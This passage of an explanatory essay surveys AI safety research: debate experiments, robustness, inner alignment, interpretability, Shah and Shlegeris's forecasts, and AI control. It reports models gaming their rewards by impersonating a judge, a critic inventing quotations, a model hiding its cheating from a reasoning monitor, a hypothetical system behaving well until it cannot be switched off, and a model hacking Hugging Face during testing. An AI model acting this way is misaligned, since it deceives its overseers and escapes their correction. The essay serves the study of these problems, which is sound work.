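In their own experiments, Carro and colleagues relied on the debaters knowing more than the judges, rather than hiding information from the judges. They recruited 507 people across five experiments and asked them about unfamiliar developments in science and technology. By design, about half started with a mistaken belief about the topic. In the main experiment, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. With a single adviser, it did not improve, going from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. Debate corrected some mistaken beliefs, but one judge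 of this kind would still be a poor supervisor, since random guessing would score 50 per cent. Weighted votes among several judges reached 65.3 per cent.

AI judges improved less consistently. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 per cent, although the drop could be due to chance.

Style can also sway human judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches in a more manipulative style without changing the facts of the story. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge, so average rhetoric would probably have a smaller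 effect. But training a debater to win would select for persuasive rhetoric in much the same way.

Whether debate helps a weaker AI judge seems to depend on the critic. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. One model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged. Debate helped in three pairs, mostly because the judge stopped accepting wrong answers. In these pairs, the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to summarise its objections without checking them. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds made no measurable difference. This fits poorly with the theory that debate gets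 its power from following a long path through the tree of arguments.

These experiments used debaters that nobody had trained to win, whereas Shah had described debate as a way of training. In August 2026 a Google DeepMind team with Shah as its last author published a test of debate training, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The team trained a model on mathematics problems using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), with rewards from a weaker judge model that never changed. In the baseline, the judge saw only the model's solution. The model learned to exploit the judge, and by 30 per cent of the way through training about 90 per cent of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

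In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that argued the solution was wrong. If six of eight judgments favoured the solution, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge stayed about as accurate as before, and the solver stayed near its best performance for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7 per cent, against 72.6 per cent for the baseline and 77.3 per cent for a model trained with the correct answers. The gain over the baseline is small, and avoiding the later collapse matters more, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

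The details are less encouraging for Shah's original premise. When critiques had no length limit, the critic won nearly every time by writing long ones, and Kenton and colleagues think fooling the judge is the default result unless designers restrict the players. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and the judge believed them. In a separate test, they rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the truth, and it learned only slowly, although the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Spotting an error is evidently not enough to win if the judge can't follow the explanation. Nobody knows whether the benefit would carry over from mathematics, which has definite answers, to questions of judgement.

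In 2019 Shah presented amplification and debate as attempts to solve the whole problem. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), of which he is the lead author, instead proposes two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to build an aligned model, using robust training and "amplified oversight", a category that includes debate. The second is to monitor the model and restrict its access, which limits the harm it can do if it is misaligned anyway.

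### Robustness

Even the best supervision covers only the situations that come up in training. Shah called an agent robust if it doesn't fail catastrophically in situations slightly different from the ones it was designed for. Image classifiers weren't robust, since a change too small for a person to see could make one label a panda as a gibbon with 99 per cent confidence.

Researchers at CHAI found a similar weakness in agents. They trained two simulated robots against each other, one kicking a football and the other defending a goal. Then they stopped training the kicker and trained a new defender against it. The new defender learned to fall down and flap about, apparently at random, and the kicker usually failed even to touch the ball.

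Shah doubted that tiny changes to pixels were a realistic threat, because a real adversary would have no reason to keep its changes small. He thought the important thing was robust motivation, so that a system keeps trying to help in every situation. Shlegeris thought achieving this was at least half of the AI safety problem, and was not very optimistic that current techniques would solve it.

Shah nevertheless predicted that the image problem would mostly go away with more data and bigger networks. Shlegeris expected robust classifiers within five to ten years at the latest, and said he would be very pessimistic about the harder problem if they hadn't arrived in about ten years.

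Progress has been slower than Shah's forecast suggested, though Shlegeris's ten years do not end until 2030. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported a record of 74 per cent accuracy under a standard attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images on which ordinary classifiers score close to 100 per cent. Larger models and more data helped, but the researchers projected that accuracy would level off at about 90 per cent. They estimated that human accuracy would level off there too, because some altered images no longer match their labels.

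### Inner alignment

An inner alignment failure is more worrying than the kicker's bad play because the system remains competent. In the Future of Life Institute's 2021 episode, Shah illustrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent jumps over enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. Researchers trained an agent on many levels, always with the coin at the far right. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it ran all the way to the right and stayed there.

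The feedback was correct throughout training, but reaching the coin was the same as reaching the right-hand end on every training level. Shah contrasted this with outer alignment failures, where the feedback is wrong. For example, someone who wants true answers might reward a system for repeating whatever credible-looking websites say. The solver that fooled Google DeepMind's judge is an outer failure by this test, because it received high rewards for wrong answers.

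Perry asked whether CoinRun showed that a system could learn an arbitrarily strange goal. Shah didn't think it was very good evidence of that. He said researchers who heard the set-up would probably have guessed the outcome, because neural networks learn a simple rule like "go right" more easily than they learn to recognise a yellow coin from pixels. When he heard the result, he thought that of course this would happen, though he didn't know of anyone who had predicted it.

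Shah's case for stranger goals was theoretical. He argued that a superintelligent system that wanted something unrelated to its task would realise that people would switch it off if it misbehaved, so it would do what they wanted until they could no longer switch it off. In training, it would behave just as well as a system without such a goal. Shah didn't claim to know which goals were likely, and he was sympathetic to the possibility that a system wouldn't care about anything enough to reshape the world for it.

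Kenton and colleagues ran a related test in which they instructed their solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and the solver went back to solving problems correctly. But they call the test relatively mild, and a model that openly follows a bad instruction is easier to correct than one that hides a goal of its own.

Shah also distinguished inner alignment failures from mesa-optimizers, the "inner optimizers" that Perry had asked about in 2019. An inner alignment failure occurs when a system in new circumstances acts as though it had the wrong objective, whereas a mesa-optimizer is a system that runs a search internally. The CoinRun agent might have learned only a habit of moving right, without running any search, and it would still have been misaligned. So evidence that present networks don't run such searches would not show that they are safe.

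### Looking inside the system

If behaviour in training can't distinguish a helpful system from a deceptive one, the supervisor needs to know what the system knows. Christiano called this property universality. Shah explained it with an example about plagiarism. An AI system reads a library of a million books and then has to write an original novel. It takes plots and passages from ten of the books and combines them into one that looks new. A supervisor who doesn't know which books the system used may have to read the whole library to detect the copying. With universality, the supervisor would know that the system had copied, and that it had done so as a trick, and could penalize it.

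In 2020 Shah thought he might be more excited about universality than about experiments on factored cognition, although he didn't know whether anyone could build a system with this property. Shlegeris, usually the less optimistic of the two, was more optimistic here and said universality would solve about half of his problem with safety. Shah worried that a system could be honest now but become deceptive later, when new opportunities appear. He compared it to teenagers who sincerely swear undying love and turn out to be wrong about themselves. Shlegeris replied that developers could select AI systems for knowing themselves well, whereas nobody had selected teenagers for swearing accurate oaths.

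Interpretability tools are the practical way to find out what a network knows, but in Part 2 Shah warned against relying on them to fix a system repeatedly. If developers use a tool to find where a system makes decisions for bad reasons, fix the problem, and repeat this often enough, they are in effect training the system to have only failures that the tool can't detect. Shah said he would be pessimistic about any system in which a tool had already found 10 or 20 different errors. In his written review a year later, he still thought that interpretability might help stop deception from arising, which he expected to be easier than catching a model that was already deceptive.

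Later experiments support the general mechanism, though their monitors read a model's output instead of examining its internal workings. In Google DeepMind's baseline, the judge became less accurate the longer the solver trained against it. OpenAI provided a closer parallel in March 2025, when Bowen Baker and colleagues penalized a model whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. After enough training, the model still cheated but no longer revealed its intention in the reasoning. The researchers advised developers not to put strong training pressure on written reasoning, even if performance suffered somewhat, so that it would remain useful for monitoring.

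## Forecasts and personal judgement: incentives, takeoff and the risk of catastrophe

### Who would pay for alignment

Developers who follow that advice give up some performance for safety. In 2020, Shah and Shlegeris disagreed most about whether companies would make such sacrifices. Shah thought they mostly would, because everyone who builds an AI system wants it to do what they intended. He expected people with no particular interest in catastrophic risk to eventually work on alignment, and thought this was already happening to some extent.

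Shlegeris answered with the example of Uber. He gives nearly every driver five stars, although he finds some clearly more pleasant than others. He thought the service would be noticeably better for him if the drivers he likes earned 30 per cent more than the ones he doesn't, but Uber doesn't seem to try very hard to arrange this. He accepted that an Uber executive might say riders care more about price, and might be right. He worried that something else is always more urgent than a mild misalignment, so nobody fixes it, and eventually everyone depends on a system that isn't aligned.

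Shlegeris expected AI advice to go the same way. A company might sell city governments a language model whose planning advice sounds good but which isn't really aligned with what the city needs. Officials would be unlikely to demand something better, because they couldn't tell the difference. Researchers who insisted on proper alignment might have a less useful product and no way to show buyers that it was safer. He could think of few cases in which businesses sold products of varying danger and customers picked the safe ones.

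Shah thought Uber's engineers probably knew about the problem and had decided it wasn't worth their time. He expected engineers to decide that such problems were worth fixing as AI systems took on more important work. He also expected users to learn from warning shots, which are visible but survivable failures. His example was an AI cashier that tries to maximize tips and learns to give customers free meals because they then tip more. If such a system got past the company's internal checks, everyone would be horrified and the company would have to do better. Regulation could deal with any companies that still didn't care. Shah pointed out that cars and aeroplanes are now very safe, though he wasn't sure regulation was the reason.

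Shlegeris didn't think those examples carried over. Cars are much less safe in poor countries. Aeroplanes are safe everywhere partly because two manufacturers dominate the market, and a safe design costs little to copy once someone has paid for it. With AI, he expected the unsafe option to be enormously profitable, so any country that didn't regulate would have an advantage.

Asked to name a high-stakes problem that the world handles well, Shah suggested biotechnology. Shlegeris replied that if the world handled AI as well as biosecurity, "there's no way we're okay". He guessed that 99 per cent of synthetic biologists would agree that it would be bad if everyone died, but that far fewer than half would agree that very dangerous research shouldn't be done. Both men wanted to bet on this.

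Shah later made clear that he was relying on the safety record. Scientists study dangerous pathogens and sometimes deliberately make them more dangerous, and several countries have had bioweapons programmes. Yet the worst accident he knew of was an anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, in the Soviet Union, which killed about 100 people. He conceded that this record would prove little if few of the pathogens could have caused a catastrophe. Anthrax, for example, is very lethal but doesn't spread easily between people. He was also assuming that Covid-19 had a natural origin, and said that a laboratory leak would change his view significantly.

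They also interpreted the history of nuclear weapons differently. Shlegeris pointed to secret US threats of nuclear strikes as failures of coordination. Shah put more weight on the fact that nuclear war never happened. He thought that surviving several close calls a year for decades would have taken an implausible amount of luck, so the usual account of those close calls was probably wrong. Neither record is a good guide to AI, because the incentives differ. As Shlegeris said in passing, very few people have an incentive to kill everyone with a pathogen, but a company does have an incentive to release a profitable AI product that is slightly unsafe.

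Competition makes this worse. Shlegeris said that if the leading company holds back its newest system for a year, the companies behind it each move up a place. Shah's best counterexample was Waymo, which had been much slower than its rivals to deploy self-driving cars, mostly because of safety, he believed. Shlegeris called this "interesting and slightly persuasive". But Shah was imagining more than 100 companies trying to build the best AI system, with 10 or 20 clear front runners, and Shlegeris couldn't see how so many would coordinate. Shlegeris said they mostly agreed on how much safety would cost but disagreed on whether any company would pay for it.

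### Gradual and sudden takeoff

Warning shots help only if there is time to respond to them, so Shah's optimism depends partly on how suddenly AI becomes powerful. Christiano proposed a way to define this in a 2018 essay. In the wording that AI Impacts quotes, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year, since 1.19 multiplied by itself four times is roughly 2. Shlegeris put the doubling time in 2020 at around 20 years, which is growth of about 3.5 per cent. (He read out the definition correctly in the episode but then described the four-year period as a fourfold increase.)

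A slow takeoff in this sense could still be over within a few years. Shah preferred the words "gradual" and "continuous", because a slow takeoff need not take longer in calendar time than a fast one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had used "slow takeoff" to mean one that takes decades or centuries. Shlegeris summarised slow takeoff as meaning that things are already insane before anyone has human-level AI.

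Christiano argued that a worse version of a technology usually comes first because it is easier to build, and that a worse version of AGI would still have an enormous effect. He thought nuclear weapons were the biggest exception in history. The best opposing argument he knew was that the step from chimpanzees to humans produced a sudden jump in what a species could do. He found the analogy weak because evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for the ability to do science, whereas AI companies select their systems for usefulness.

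Perry asked whether a system that could improve itself would break this pattern. Shlegeris replied that before anyone builds a system that is very good at improving itself, someone will build one that is fairly good at it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, rejected this account entirely and expected growth to stay at about 5 per cent a year until an AI system killed everyone within seconds.

Shlegeris leaned towards a gradual takeoff but could imagine being wrong. Relativity is the classic example of an idea that somebody could have had decades earlier, and he guessed that the number of very bright teenagers set on becoming AI researchers had grown tenfold in ten years. One of them might find something everyone else had missed. Shah thought this was possible, but only if a new approach overtook deep learning and then reached human level very quickly, before other researchers had made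 the easy improvements.

They also disagreed about how much a gradual takeoff would help. Shah greatly valued being able to test safety methods on real but weaker systems. Shlegeris thought the most important parts might be impossible to test this way, because some problems don't arise in a system about as capable as a dog, and methods that control dogs don't necessarily control people.

### Odds and dates

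Perry asked both guests for numerical estimates. In the table, "catastrophe" means human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. "Longtermists" are people who give great weight to the distant future.

| Question (2020) | Shah | Shlegeris |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe | 5%, or 10% without work by longtermists | 50% |
| Chance of a gradual takeoff | 95% if AGI comes within a couple of decades; 80% if it takes three to five decades; 65–70% if it takes centuries | 70% |
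| Chance of good, cheap alignment methods in time | A little under 30% | 30% |
| Median date for AGI | About 2050 | About 2040 |

None of these figures came from a model. Shah said he had partly anchored on the 10 per cent he had given in an earlier interview. In a written comment, he reached 5 per cent by supposing that longtermists could halve that risk. He first presented the 5 per cent as unconditional, then remembered that it assumed a gradual takeoff. His takeoff figures did not account for other people's opinions, and he predicted that five hours with someone from MIRI would make him think a sudden takeoff more likely.

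If catastrophe is negligible once good, cheap alignment methods exist, Shlegeris's entire 50 per cent chance of catastrophe must come from the 70 per cent of cases without them. The chance of catastrophe in those cases is then 0.5 ÷ 0.7, or about 71 per cent, a figure he didn't state. The same calculation for Shah, again using 30 per cent for the methods, gives 0.05 ÷ 0.7, or about 7 per cent. These figures are inferred from rough guesses, but a tenfold gap is too large for rounding to explain. Shah was slightly less hopeful than Shlegeris about the technical methods, but more hopeful overall because he thought there was perhaps a 30 per cent chance that the first thing people tried would work, and because he expected them to coordinate if it didn't.

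In 2021 Shah gave the same 5 and 10 per cent, and called them his "cached" answer. In the Future of Life Institute interview that year, he also considered a world in which nobody tries to solve the problem, and companies fine-tune a language model on human feedback in the most obvious way and deploy it even if it is clearly causing harm during training. He put the chance of extinction in that world at 33 to 70 per cent, but said he didn't much like discussing probabilities because the ways of producing them are "utterly arbitrary". He was more confident that nobody could rule out a catastrophe. He said that building AGI without a positive argument that AI is safe is like touching a pan on a lit stove on the chance that someone put it there only a few seconds ago.

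He also said that on most days he thought structural risks were more likely than accidents to end badly. A structural risk comes from the way many people and AI systems interact, not from one system with the wrong goal. For example, an economy run largely by AI might grow enormously while producing less and less that people need. He worked on alignment anyway, partly because it suited him better and partly because it seemed to have one or two core problems, whereas each structural risk would probably need its own solution.

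Forecasting methods have not improved much. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), insiders now call their estimates of the odds p(doom), but there is still no scientific way to determine them.

Shah puts no percentage on his newest position. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours interviewed him in December 2025 and summarises his view by saying that catastrophic misalignment is plausible but unlikely. In the transcript, *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, Shah argues that developers train systems on tasks lasting a week or a month at most. A system that learns to cheat on such tasks will probably learn to grab reward within that time, which doesn't require taking over the world. He admits that the habit might carry over to longer tasks. He isn't much reassured by how well current models seem to behave, because the problems that first worried him arise only when people can no longer follow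 a system's reasoning.

### What form the systems would take

Some of the forecasts concerned the kind of AI that people would build. Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services is a picture of a future in which many services each do a limited task with limited time and computing power, and no single system pursues long-term goals. In Part 2 of the Future of Life Institute survey, Shah explained how this could still lead to superintelligence. AI research consists of limited tasks, such as cleaning data and trying out network designs. Once services can do most of these tasks, they can be used to improve AI without any single system improving itself.

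This arrangement would allow some safety measures that a single agent doesn't. One service could predict whether people would approve of what the others were doing. If the service managing a paperclip company started consulting a synthetic biology service, someone could ask why. Drexler accepted that the network as a whole might still behave dangerously.

Shah thought this was the most likely single path, though not more likely than all the others combined, and he expected integrated agents to follow. As evidence, he said in Part 1 of the Future of Life Institute survey that engineers once built speech and image recognition systems from separate hand-designed modules, until single networks trained end to end did far better. Shah said Drexler would probably reply that this is true of narrow tasks, but that high-level tasks gain little from having all the information in one place, as with corporations,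 which divide their work among specialists. Shah answered that corporations do this because human brains are small, a limit that AI systems need not share.

So far Shah has been mostly right. He told Wiblin that Google DeepMind has to produce a single set of weights for Gemini, its main AI model, that meets perhaps 100 requirements at once, such as following instructions, speaking many languages and running fast. Drexler's picture still holds in minor ways, since the company also uses separate filters outside the model that it can update more easily.

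While criticising impact measures, Shlegeris said he thought developers would probably use reinforcement learning on systems that receive their goal as an English sentence, and that this would make the systems "aligned enough to be usable for things that aren't very hard". That is close to how people now use AI agents, though he didn't spell out the earlier stage, in which a network learns from an enormous amount of text.

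By 2021 Shah saw foundation models as the most concrete path to AGI. To make one, developers train a very large network to predict data such as internet text, and the network picks up a great deal of knowledge without being built for any particular task. They then use instructions or a little further training to get it to do what they want. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could often manage a simple task after two or three examples, while a network trained from scratch might need thousands. Much of alignment research therefore became about getting a model to use knowledge it already had.

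Shah was sure that companies would train such models on human preferences, because this makes the models more useful. He was less sure that companies would look for hidden failures unless they had dedicated safety teams. He also expected many well-resourced companies to develop AI and sell access to it, so no single organisation or system would control the world. He felt fairly comfortable with that, provided somebody solved alignment, but thought a central authority might be better if some technologies turned out to be capable of causing extinction.

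### The forecasts and events up to December 2026

World output has not yet doubled within four years, so takeoff has not begun by Christiano's measure. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Axios in September that models were "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities". This fits poorly with the gradual view, on which weaker systems would transform the economy before very capable ones existed. It doesn't vindicate Yudkowsky either, because businesses may just be slow to adopt existing systems. Neither Shah's median date for AGI (2050) nor Shlegeris's (2040) has passed, but progress since 2020 makes Shlegeris's look better.

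Capabilities had improved fairly smoothly up to the time of Shah's December 2025 interview. He expected AI to speed up AI research over years, not months, because the first automated researchers would be expensive and inefficient. In his view, most AI progress so far had produced better tools, which make researchers more productive as a microscope does. A much sharper acceleration would need AI systems that come up with new ideas themselves and that developers can copy freely. Even then, he told Wiblin, progress would be smooth relative to the computing power and labour behind it, but it could be very fast in calendar time, leaving people less time to react to warning shots.

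Shah predicted that in a gradual takeoff, almost nobody would still dismiss the worry about superintelligence as nonsense. Senior people in the industry now discuss it openly. Royle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out* that one of Shah's colleagues, Lila Ibrahim, doesn't rule out human extinction. There have also been incidents, including one in July 2026 in which an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face while being tested.

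The response has been slower. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI, as Reason reports in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The bill has not become law. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and go past each limit only with adequate safeguards. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, offered to collaborate but objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the suggested measure would be easy to game. Shah had hoped that companies would discuss limits, as they are now doing. But none of this yet obliges a company to give up a profitable product, which Shlegeris doubted would happen.

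Shah no longer puts much faith in companies' promises. In *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, he points out that Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, repeatedly used the word "commit", but later versions weakened the language. He thinks the changes were sensible because the best safety measures change as research advances, but the episode shows that a company can get out of a commitment when it wants to. He would prefer outside auditors with enough access and time to understand the details.

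Such auditors would also be free of the biases of people inside the companies. Shah wasn't sure that the political climate would allow these audits, and suggested public safety scorecards as a step towards them. His favourite, AI Lab Watch, is the work of one person, Zach Stein-Perlman, who reads the companies' safety documents closely and spends perhaps half of his time on it. Scorecards might help with a problem Shlegeris raised in 2020, which is that buyers can't tell which AI products are safe.

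Shah's description of AI companies has also moved closer to the Uber example. He told Wiblin that outsiders should treat the companies as apathetic rather than hostile. He said they care about safety but can make only a few safety improvements at a time, because any change to a model can stop it from meeting other requirements. He expects AI to speed up alignment research about as much as other AI research. He is less confident about governance, which needs different skills and where people may not want to use AI.

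Shlegeris's organisation, Redwood Research, studies AI control, which means limiting the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned. Shah called this probably the most useful outside research for Google DeepMind. He expects the company to rely in the medium term on arguments based on AI control to show that using Gemini internally is safe.
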